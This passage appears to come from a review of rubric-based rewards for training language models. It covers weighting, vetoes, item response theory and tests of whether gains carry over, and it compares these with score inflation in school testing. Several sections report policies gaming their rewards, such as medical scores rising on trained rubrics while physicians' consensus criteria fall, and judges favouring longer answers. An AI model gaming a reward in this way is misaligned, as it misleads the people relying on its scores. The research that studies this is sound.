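Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a criterion's weight. Suppose four replies are identical except that one of them suggests a covering. Its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the only difference were that one reply explained when to see a doctor, the advantages would be the same, although that criterion has more than three times the weight. Weights therefore matter only when different responses in a group do better on different criteria. Such conflicts must often be absent, because Yazdani and colleagues found that between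 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the data and the policy, got the same verdict for every response in a group.

### Are weights worth the trouble?

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as success in graduate school from several measurements. Equal weights often predicted about as well as weights fitted to data, and better than experts' overall judgements. Somebody still had to choose relevant measurements and know whether a higher value on each one predicted a better or worse outcome.

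Debra Sandilands and colleagues (2014) compared four weighting schemes of varying complexity for clinical checklists, using three sittings of a Canadian licensing OSCE (objective structured clinical examination). The simpler schemes gave similar reliability and pass rates to the more complex ones, and few candidates passed under one scheme but failed under another. They concluded that experts could better spend their time on other parts of the examination.

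The burn rubric shows why weights often make little difference. If its five criteria varied independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the weighted and equally weighted totals would be the sum of the weights divided by √(5 × the sum of their squares), which is 3.9 ÷ √(5 × 3.39), or about 0.95. If the criteria correlated with one another at 0.3, as they might when responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, the two totals would correlate at 0.98.

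*Rubrics as Rewards* got a similar result when training a model. A model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, against 37.2% with them. The difference is too small to show that the labels do harm, since two runs with apparently the same set-up differed by 1.3 points. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Together, these results suggest that choosing the criteria matters more than weighting them.

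But weights matter more in a rubric reward than in a licensing examination, which adds up so many items from many stations that a badly chosen weight has little effect on the total. A rubric reward often depends on seven or eight verdicts about one response, so the weights can decide which response wins, as A and B show. An average correlation of 0.95 doesn't help much if the exceptions are replies that fail to mention seeing a doctor.

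### Vetoes

Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a response is "invalid" if it lacks an essential criterion. The weighted average doesn't enforce this, since B lacks one and still gets 0.74. The developer could raise the weights of the essential criteria until no combination of other criteria makes up for missing one. In the burn rubric, each essential criterion would need a weight above 1.9, the sum of the other three weights. In a rubric with 30 criteria, an essential criterion's weight might need to be many times larger than any of the other weights, and a veto would then be simpler.

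British driving tests work in a similar way. A candidate can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but one serious fault means failure however good the rest of the drive was. This makes sense for dangerous errors, but it works less well for training if the rubric writer labels too many criteria essential. In the medical rubrics of *Rubrics as Rewards*, essential criteria make up 31% of the total, or more than two per question.

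A veto also makes some of the judge's errors more serious. If the judge wrongly refuses credit on 5% of essential criteria, and a rubric has two, about one in ten responses that meet both will get nothing. With a weighted average, the response would lose only that criterion's share of the reward.

Multiplying the scores is less abrupt than a veto. Shan and Shao list reward models for mathematics and code that multiply the scores of the steps in a solution. One very low score brings the whole reward close to zero, but a doubtful step scored at 0.5 only halves it.

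### All-or-nothing against partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward treats every criterion as essential. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with partial credit by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. One version of the model got a reward of 1 only for meeting every criterion. Another got the fraction of criteria it met, and a third got the average of those two rewards.

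They tested the models on 1,645 conversations with criteria written by experts. In some, the user gave six or more instructions at once. In others, the model had to follow instructions from earlier in the conversation, or from a system prompt, which contains instructions that apply throughout. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
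| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of both rewards | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

He et al. give 55.7 as the average in the last row, but the three scores average 52.8. The 55.7 may be a copy of the first score. Using the correct average moves the mixed reward from second place, as they report, to last.

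The all-or-nothing reward did best on average, but the test was also all-or-nothing, which favoured the model trained that way. A response that met nine criteria out of ten would get no credit. Strangely, partial credit produced by far the best score on earlier instructions but left the model worse on complex instructions than it was before training. The mixed reward did worse than both of the others on earlier instructions, which is hard to explain unless chance differences between runs are large. Showing that the all-or-nothing reward is generally better would take repeated runs and a second test that gives partial credit.

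He and colleagues suggest that partial credit may add noise because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. This is only half convincing, because an all-or-nothing reward protects better against false credit for poor responses but worse against false refusals for good ones. A response that fails three criteria gets an undeserved all-or-nothing reward only if the judge wrongly gives credit on all three. But with eight criteria, one mistake can change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0, while it changes a fractional reward by an eighth. If the judge wrongly refused credit on 5% of criteria, independently, a response that met all eight would get the all-or-nothing reward only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

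An all-or-nothing reward suits short lists of instructions that a capable policy can already follow some of the time, because meeting every criterion gets harder as the list grows. Suppose the policy meets each of eight criteria 80% of the time, independently. It then meets all eight in 17% of responses, and in a group of eight responses there is a 23% chance that every response fails and GRPO gets no training signal. With 30 criteria, as in the medical rubrics from *RubricHub*, about one response in 800 would succeed.

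### One mark with the criteria in view

The rules so far all calculate the reward from separate verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tried the rubric-guided overall score, or implicit aggregation. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric with its importance labels, then rates the response from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to consider all the criteria "holistically", with no formula for how much each one counts. The program then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

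In one of the best-known papers on rubric rewards, the method that did best overall in medicine and science was a holistic mark from a judge given a list of criteria, much like the "proficient" mark for the decimal question. That paper, *Rubrics as Rewards*, describes analytic scoring with a fixed weighted sum as more controllable and easier to interpret, but brittle and hard to tune.

An overall mark might do better because the judge can take into account that B's missing advice matters more for a large burn than a small one, or that a response mentions every required point but contradicts itself. Sadler similarly argued that the effects of criteria depend on one another. The judge also doesn't have to turn a half-met criterion into a yes or a no.

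Still, the result seems to conflict with Dawes, who found that simple sums beat experts' overall judgements, but the two comparisons aren't equivalent. Dawes mostly combined existing measurements, whereas the separate verdicts in *Rubrics as Rewards* came from GPT-4o-mini, which gave false credit fairly often in later tests. The paper also tried only one set of weights for the prompt-specific rubrics. A cleaner experiment would collect the verdicts once, then compare a formula's score with the overall mark from a judge that sees the same verdicts.

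An overall mark also doesn't show a developer which criterion a response failed, and it leaves more room for a halo effect. With 16 responses per prompt and only ten possible ratings, some responses must tie. The five criteria in the burn rubric can produce 32 patterns of verdicts, which the rubric's weights turn into 20 different rewards. Equal weights would give six, and all-or-nothing scoring would give two.

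### Letting the responses set the weights

Some newer methods set weights according to how the policy is currently doing. DIVA, one of the methods that Yazdani and colleagues tested, weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts across the group. For yes/no verdicts, this is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that meet the criterion. In the burn example, the cooling criterion gets a weight of 0.19 because three of the four replies meet it. The doctor, duration and covering criteria get 0.25 each, and the pitfall gets almost nothing because every reply avoids it. A then scores 0.47 and B 0.73. These weights don't account for the fact that advice about doctors matters more than advice about a covering.

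POW3R, another such method, starts with human-assigned weights and increases the weights of criteria on which responses differ, so it keeps some of the original priorities. But responses can also appear to differ because the judge is inconsistent, and both methods may then give more weight to an unreliable criterion.

Yazdani and colleagues tested this by corrupting verdicts on a fixed 30% of criteria and measuring how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean, equally weighted verdicts. At one level of corruption in the medical data, the similarity was 50% for equal weights, 48% for assigned weights, 44% for POW3R and 39% for DIVA. The comparison slightly favored equal weights because the target used them too.

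### Difficulty and discrimination

Rubric Response Theory, the method that Yazdani and colleagues propose, replaces the sum altogether. It borrows from item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing organisations use to estimate a candidate's ability from their pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the candidate is a response, the questions are criteria, and the ability is the response's overall quality, z. The model assumes that:

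probability of meeting a criterion = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a is how sharply the probability rises around that point. If difficulty and discrimination are both 1, a response of quality 0 meets the criterion 16% of the time and one of quality 2 meets it 84% of the time. Raising the discrimination to 2 changes these to 2% and 98%, so the verdict is much stronger evidence of which response is better.

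A small neural network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The system updates the network with new verdicts from each training step as the policy improves. It then estimates the quality that best explains all of a response's verdicts, assuming beforehand that most responses have a quality near zero, and uses that estimate as the reward. The network predicts only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 between its predictions and how often responses actually failed the criteria.

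Responses with equal totals can now get different rewards. Suppose two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2, and both have a discrimination of 1. If one response meets only the harder criterion and another meets only the easier one, each has one point, but the most probable quality is 0.62 for the first and 0.43 for the second. Meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality because a poor response rarely meets one. Differences in discrimination can also break ties. With the logistic curve, a common alternative in testing, difficulty alone can't break a tie.

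Rubric Response Theory doesn't solve the problem of A and B, because it doesn't use the assigned weights and so has no direct way to favour the reply with both essentials. If the doctor criterion is hard (1), duration and covering are average (0), cooling is easy (−1), the pitfall is very easy to avoid (−2), and all discriminations are 1, then B gets 0.56 and A gets 0.08. With equal discriminations, the response that met more criteria ranked higher in every such comparison in the medical and science data. A would win only if the model learned that the doctor criterion was a much better sign of quality than the others.

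Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on four collections of rubrics. Ordinary GRPO with assigned weights produced responses that met 73.4% of criteria on average. Rubric Response Theory raised this by 1.7 points, and POW3R raised it by about half as much. Each figure comes from one training run, and the advantage disappeared with two other models, where the difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is too little evidence to show that the method generally trains better models.

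There may have been too few ties for reducing them to produce a larger gain. In groups of eight responses, assigned weights left 5.8% of pairs tied in the medical data and 20.6% in science. Rubric Response Theory reduced these to 3.6% and 19.1%. Many of the remaining ties in science are probably between responses with identical verdicts, which no way of combining verdicts can separate.

The reduction in judge calls looks more useful. Adaptive tests choose each question according to the candidate's earlier answers, and the same approach can be used to choose which criteria to grade next. With half of the criteria graded, the model trained this way scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO and full grading. Grading a random half lowered the score of ordinary GRPO by 2.3 points. On medical and science prompts, choosing criteria adaptively cut the time per training step by 24%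 to 29%.

All of this assumes that a better response is more likely to meet each criterion. That would fail for a criterion that rewards asking a question experts skip as unnecessary, as the practising doctors in Hodges and colleagues' study probably did. The probability of meeting such a criterion falls as quality rises, but the model requires discrimination to be positive. Nearly duplicate criteria are a less serious problem because, although the model counts them as separate evidence, a weighted sum does the same.

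## Training on the reward and testing whether gains carry over

A policy's score on its training rubrics usually rises because the policy is trained to raise it. To find out whether the responses have improved, researchers need a test that training didn't reward directly. A gain on that test is stronger evidence of improvement when the test has less in common with training.

| Test | What it may share with training | Example |
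| --- | --- | --- |
| New prompts with similar rubrics | The kind of prompt, the rubric writer and the judge | Prompts held back from the training collection |
| Rubrics by other authors | Credit for listed content, and sometimes the judge | HealthBench's physician-written criteria, after training on criteria by GPT-4o |
| Tests without rubrics | The subject, or a judge's taste for long answers | Multiple-choice questions, or a model choosing between two whole responses |
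| Human judgement | The kind of task | Researchers comparing two research plans |

If the same judge grades answers in training and testing, a policy that has learned which phrases the judge favors will score well in both. The choice of baseline also matters, because beating the untrained model shows that training helped but not that the criteria did.

### New prompts from the same collection

The small training run in *Autorubric* establishes little about whether gains carry over, because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 320 prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and tested it every five steps on 81 held-out prompts. The average score on those prompts rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30.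 Responses also became a third shorter, so added length doesn't explain the higher scores.

The researchers chose step 25 as the best of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) using the same 81 prompts. The reported p-value of .032 implies that the gain has a standard error of about 0.018. If training had changed nothing and the checkpoints' scores varied independently, the best of the ten would still beat the starting model by about 0.02 on average, so luck could account for half of the reported gain.

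Two tests further removed from the training setup were inconclusive. In the first, both models wrote new responses, and GPT-5.4-mini's grades showed a gain of 0.023 (p = .243). The second was IFEval, in which programs check whether a response follows instructions about, for example, length or punctuation. Pass rates held steady or rose for eight of nine types of instruction, but the overall change could easily be due to chance (p = .28).

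### Physicians' criteria and multiple-choice questions

*Rubrics as Rewards* reports a much larger experiment. The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on each of their two collections of about 20,000 prompts, using GRPO for 300 steps. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric, either with or without a reference answer.

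The best rubric method, the rubric-guided overall score, beat scoring without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so for a model that scores 35%, a 7% gain is about 2.5 percentage points, or five of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions.

The smaller gain is better evidence of generalisation, because a policy can't earn points on a multiple-choice question by mentioning more things. Still, the researchers chose science prompts to match GPQA-Diamond's subject categories. Their error bars cover ten test runs with reshuffled answer options, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

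GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench test responses. Every trained model could have learned what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly, so comparing the trained models with one another is fairer than comparing them with the untrained model. But this comparison may still favor the rubric-trained model, because it learned from GPT-4o-mini's grades against specific criteria, and HealthBench also uses specific criteria.

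The smaller HealthBench experiment that compared physician-written rubrics with model-written ones also included judges without a rubric, which helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| | Judge has no rubric | Judge has a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom right cell, the rubric writer used the reference answer. Rubrics raised the score by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 points with them. Part of this gain probably comes from knowledge that a weaker judge gets from rubrics written by a stronger model. All four cases used overall marks, so the table provides no evidence that marking criteria separately helps.

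Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that rubrics written without reference answers did as well as a judge that had those answers, with scores of 32.0% and 31.7% respectively. They write that even this rubric variant, their weakest, "significantly surpasses" the reference-based score, but the 0.3-point gap is smaller than the 1.3-point gap between their two apparently identical runs.

In the runs that compared judges of different sizes, rubrics raised the score from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. That is a relative gain of 10%, well below the 31% in the headline result. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, rubrics hardly raised the score.

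### When two sets of criteria disagree

A test that uses rubrics written by other people can still miss serious damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) graded the same medical responses on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each conversation. Physicians agreed on the other set, which measures whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, for example by clearly telling them to seek emergency care.

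The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and rubrics from the RubricHub collection. The reward was a weighted sum of separate verdicts. The score on the conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The consensus score fell in all three training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not given the training rewards, graded both sets of criteria, so a difference in judges can't explain the opposite results.

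Papers usually report the score on conversation-specific criteria, as *Rubrics as Rewards* does. Its policy may not have had this problem, because the paper used a different model and different rubrics, and its best method used an overall score. But its HealthBench gain doesn't rule the problem out.

The researchers also asked two judge models to choose between responses from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. A model's overall preference is therefore not a neutral standard either.

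The study also compared rubric rewards with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample responses. The researchers trained a separate model for each subject. The table gives the change in score from the untrained model, for policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Rubric reward, 4B | Imitation, 4B | Rubric reward, 8B | Imitation, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WritingBench | +15.3 | +14.7 | +14.2 | +14.3 |
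| Creative-v3 (writing) | +7.2 | +7.6 | +2.8 | +7.8 |
| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | +4.4 | +8.7 | +5.7 | +11.5 |
| HealthBench | +5.8 | +9.1 | +5.0 | +9.0 |
| ResearchQA (science) | +11.1 | +11.4 | +9.9 | +11.5 |
| MedQA (multiple choice) | −2.6 | −5.7 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | +3.6 | −5.1 | +6.9 | −12.0 |

On the five tests in which a model grades written responses, imitation usually matched or beat the rubric reward. The rubric reward did better on multiple-choice questions, especially in science. The gains on GPQA-Diamond also support the earlier result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, since the science training used the same data with newer policies. Medical rubric scores improved, but performance on the medical exam questions in MedQA did not.

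### The same judge with and without a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* comes closest to a direct test of splitting the judgement into checklist items. The researchers wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each instruction, and a 72-billion-parameter judge, with help from programs, scored both on each item. The researchers then used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item.

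They then repeated the training without a checklist. The same judge received nearly the same instructions and again produced 25 scores per response, but each score was for the whole response. In another version, the judge separately rated four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) from 1 to 5. A third version used preferences from Skywork, then a leading reward model.

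| Test | Before training | One overall mark | Four fixed qualities | Checklist | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (every constraint met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

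(Two figures in the paper look wrong. It gives Skywork's IFEval average as 76.0, but the four scores behind it average 76.4. The FollowBench figure for four fixed qualities is 72.6, but the scores for the five difficulty levels average 70.1.)

InFoBench and FollowBench check whether a response meets an instruction's requirements. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge compares the response with another model's response to the same request. Training with one overall score lowered the model's results on four of the five tests, whereas training with the checklist improved them on all five.

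The checklist also drew on flawed responses, so it gave the judge extra information as well as a way to split its judgement. The direct method, which uses the instruction alone, adds less information and so makes a cleaner comparison. Training with its checklists produced scores of 84.3 on InFoBench, 72.8 on FollowBench and 76.9 on IFEval. All three are higher than with one overall mark, and the InFoBench gain is as large as with the better checklist. But InFoBench also breaks each instruction into yes/no questions, so it closely resembles this training. On IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, the model scored slightly lower than before training.

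Even the better checklist raised the IFEval average by only 1.3 points. Most of that came from lenient scoring, which tidies up a response before checking it. Under strict scoring, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 72.5% to 72.6%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

The version with four fixed qualities helps to separate the effect of splitting the score from the effect of writing criteria for each prompt. It beat the single overall score by 3.9 points on InFoBench, 3.5 on Arena-Hard and 5.3 on AlpacaEval, where it also beat the checklist. Prompt-specific items helped most with following detailed instructions. A few broad qualities seem to have worked about as well for general conversation, although the runs compared also used different rating scales and learning rates.

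### Rubrics against reward models

The title of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* is too broad for the paper's results. The checklist reward beat the Skywork reward model on all three tests of instruction following, but Skywork won on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, where it led 44.8 to 36.2 without the adjustment for length. These results make sense because a reward model learns from choices between pairs of responses, which is close to how AlpacaEval works, while a checklist resembles a test of whether a response meets listed requirements.

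Some of the gain on such preference tests can come from longer responses. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on WildChat with GRPO, using rubrics from several methods. With the simplest method, called "direct", the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 17.3% to 24.0%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.8%, about a third as much. The score on BiGGen-Bench, which grades each response against a prompt-specific rubric, barely changed (64.2 to 64.4).

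We would expect the opposite result if gains simply shrank with distance from training, because AlpacaEval doesn't use a rubric and so seems the more distant test. But its judge may score longer responses higher, as the training judge does. The two judges were also related here, since GPT-4.1-mini gave the rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the tests.

*RubricArmor* (2026) reports a similar experiment with rubrics for 2,000 WildChat queries and three policies. Every rubric method improved all three policies on BiGGen-Bench and AlpacaEval, which suggests that the gains don't depend on one rubric writer. The paper's own method did best on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. But the baselines were other ways of generating rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether a current reward model would have trained the policies better.

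*Open Rubric System* (2026) compares rubrics with reward models as judges rather than as training rewards. On RM-Bench, a test similar to RewardBench, some reward models are right on more than 90% of easy pairs but fewer than half of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The paper's rubric system performed more evenly across easy and hard pairs. This is only weak evidence that rubrics would give better training results, because RewardBench accuracy was a poor predictor of the training results for checklists and reward models.

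### Research plans read by experts

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans and had people evaluate the trained model. Research plans are hard to check automatically because carrying one out can take months. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with ten things a good plan for that goal should contain. This produced 6,872 training goals for machine learning.

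A frozen copy of the starting model acted as the judge. For each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justified and efficient, and listed any that were violated. The reward was the share of rubric items with no violations, and plans over 750 words lost a full point. The policy started as the same model as the judge, but the judge could see the rubric, which made judging a plan easier than writing one.

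Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. On a ten-point scale, the average rating was 7.89 for the trained model's plans and 7.31 for the untrained model's.

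| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Which plan better meets the requirements of the goal? | 77.1% |
| Which plan would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which plan is a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which plan is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which plan is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that a rubric reward can produce work that people find more useful, and the word limit makes length an unlikely explanation. However, the experts judged the plans without seeing them carried out, and they thought the untrained model's plans were more feasible in nearly two thirds of comparisons. As training went on, the judge also scored plans higher on efficiency, one of the seven guidelines, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored them lower.

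Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide when to stop training. After about step 120, the judge's scores kept rising but Claude's began to diverge, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

They also trained separate models on goals from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects. Three frontier models graded the plans against rubrics. The model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on preprint goals, where it beat the model trained on preprints. It must have learned something general about writing plans, but that could be thoroughness or a style that rubric graders score highly in any subject. The graders agreed only weakly with the human experts about which plan was better (kappa .297), and the experts assessed only plans for machine-learning goals.

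The human test compared the trained model with its starting point, so it doesn't show whether separate criteria were necessary. Tests on a 4-billion-parameter policy give some indication. Claude judged that the policy's plans met 12.0% of items before training and 29.7% after training with both the general guidelines and the goal-specific items. Training with the guidelines alone gave 20.9%, and training with the goal-specific items alone gave 19.8%. Both parts of the rubric seem to help, although Claude graded with both, which favoured the model trained on both.

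Imitation failed badly here. After fine-tuning on reference plans that met 24.1% of items, the small model met only 3.4%. It copied the plans' style, down to the same opening word, but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. But imitation worked well on written tests in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so its value as an alternative to rubric rewards seems to depend heavily on the sample responses and the task.

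### Students who work with rubrics

Education researchers have asked whether students who work with a rubric write better or only learn to satisfy that rubric. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which rubrics raised academic performance by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 67th percentile.

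That is a substantial gain, but it is weak evidence about transfer to new tasks. In this kind of study, students get the rubric before starting the task or while revising, so they may improve by checking their work against it. A language model usually doesn't see the rubric, so its gains on new prompts have to come from what it has learned.

*The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (Andrade, 2001) measured both students' writing performance and their knowledge of the criteria. Eighth-grade students wrote three essays, and only the treatment group received a rubric for each. That group scored higher on average on one of the three essays, and its members tended to name more of the criteria for good writing in a final questionnaire. They had apparently learned some of the criteria, but this did not reliably improve their essays.

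The effects of rubrics vary a lot between studies, and Jonsson and colleagues examined 15 of the better studies to find out why. In those where rubrics worked, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised. Like Popham, the researchers prefer rubrics that fit several similar tasks. Policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics have to learn what the tasks have in common without a shared rubric.

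## How students and teachers adapt to a known rubric

Students who know the criteria can use them to improve their work, but they can also just aim for the marks. Teachers have reason to help them do this if pay, jobs or a school's reputation depend on the results. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, warned that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching, and that teachers then neglect the broader goal.

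Most of the evidence comes from American state tests, which include many questions that need no rubric. This evidence is still relevant because a rubric, like a test, covers only part of what matters, and people can learn which part.

### How scores can rise faster than learning

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies the ways teachers prepare pupils for tests, and *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) gives a later version. Teachers can spend more time on a subject, work harder or find better methods, and scores then rise because pupils have learned more. They can also shift time within a subject towards the content on the test, which Koretz calls reallocation. They can coach pupils on incidental features of the test, such as the format of the questions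 or details of the scoring rubric, or they can cheat.

Suppose a maths course covers percentages, slopes and probability, which matter equally. Half of the test is on percentages and half on slopes. A class starts with 60% mastery of each topic. The table shows what might happen next (the figures are illustrative).

| Teacher's response | Percentages | Slopes | Probability | Average mastery | Test score | Inflation |
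| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Better teaching | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Reallocation | 75 | 75 | 45 | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| Coaching | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Cheating | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 30 |

Reallocation inflates the score only as a measure of the whole course, because the pupils really are better at everything on the test. Each topic's contribution to the inflation is its share of the test minus its share of the course, multiplied by the change in mastery. Percentages and slopes each contribute (1/2 − 1/3) × 15 = 2.5 points, and probability contributes (0 − 1/3) × (−15) = 5 points, for a total of 10.

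Inflation and harm can each occur without the other. In this example, reallocation raises average mastery from 60% to 65%. If the teacher had taken the time from something outside the course, and mastery of probability had stayed at 60%, average mastery would have been 70%, and the test would still have overstated it by five points. Taking time from music to teach more maths doesn't inflate the maths score, though the pupils may learn less music.

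After coaching, a correct answer is no longer good evidence that a pupil has the skill being tested. Koretz mentions a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that suggested memorising common sets of whole numbers that fit Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who does this can find the missing side of some triangles without understanding the theorem. Coaching can be justified if a test format is so unusual that pupils would otherwise score below their real ability. In most other cases, Koretz expects it to inflate scores or waste time.

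### Predictable questions

Reallocation and coaching work only if teachers can predict what will be on the test, and often they can. Koretz describes a study of maths tests in New York and Massachusetts from 2006 to 2008. Over three years, New York's grade 8 test covered only 58% of the state's standards (official statements of what pupils should learn), while the Massachusetts test covered 90%. In four years, New York tested one algebra standard, about angles formed by parallel and intersecting lines, six times. It never tested another, about representing numerical information in several ways.

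The questions on a standard could also be very similar. New York's standard on percentages listed uses such as tax, interest, commission and sale prices. Over five years, 11 of the 12 questions on it required pupils to calculate a given percentage of a given amount, and sometimes to add or subtract the result. On scientific notation, four of five questions asked which of four numbers was the largest. Pupils could answer these without knowing what an exponent is if a teacher told them to pick the number with the biggest exponent and to settle ties by looking at the number in front.

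Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of the test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on those standards. But test writers may also test most often the standards that teachers would emphasise anyway, so this pattern alone doesn't show how much of the difference the tests caused.

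Test makers have good reasons to keep a test predictable. Adapting old questions is cheaper than inventing new ones, similar questions make scores easier to compare from year to year, and surprises can lead teachers and parents to protest. According to Koretz, ignoring the effects of this predictability makes scores more precise (more reliable) but often badly misleading (less valid).

Matching the test more closely to the standards doesn't solve score inflation. An article in Education Week (2008) points out that scores can inflate even when everything on the test is important, if teachers neglect important material that isn't on it. Too close a match can make the test even easier to predict.

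### Kentucky's two sets of scores

Researchers usually look for inflation by comparing gains on a state test with gains on a test that schools have little reason to prepare for. In the United States, the second test is often the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils from about 100 schools for each state, grade and subject, and the results have little direct effect on any one school.

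In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and sanctions for schools, and the legislature required the test to reflect NAEP's content. Pupils mostly had to write answers or carry out tasks instead of answering multiple-choice questions. After two years, grade 4 reading scores had not risen on NAEP, but on the state test they had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the earlier scores to about the 77th percentile.

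In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron found that over three years, Kentucky's maths scores in grades 4 and 8 had risen about four times as much on the state test as on NAEP. If NAEP measured the real improvement, about three quarters of the gain on the state test was inflation. This estimate is rough because the two tests may have differed in how well they matched what Kentucky's schools were supposed to teach.

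*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) similarly found that Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. This is fairly convincing because teachers had little reason to play down their own success.

Real improvement may have come later. Kentucky's grade 4 reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but the exclusion of pupils with disabilities raised some doubt about the result. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

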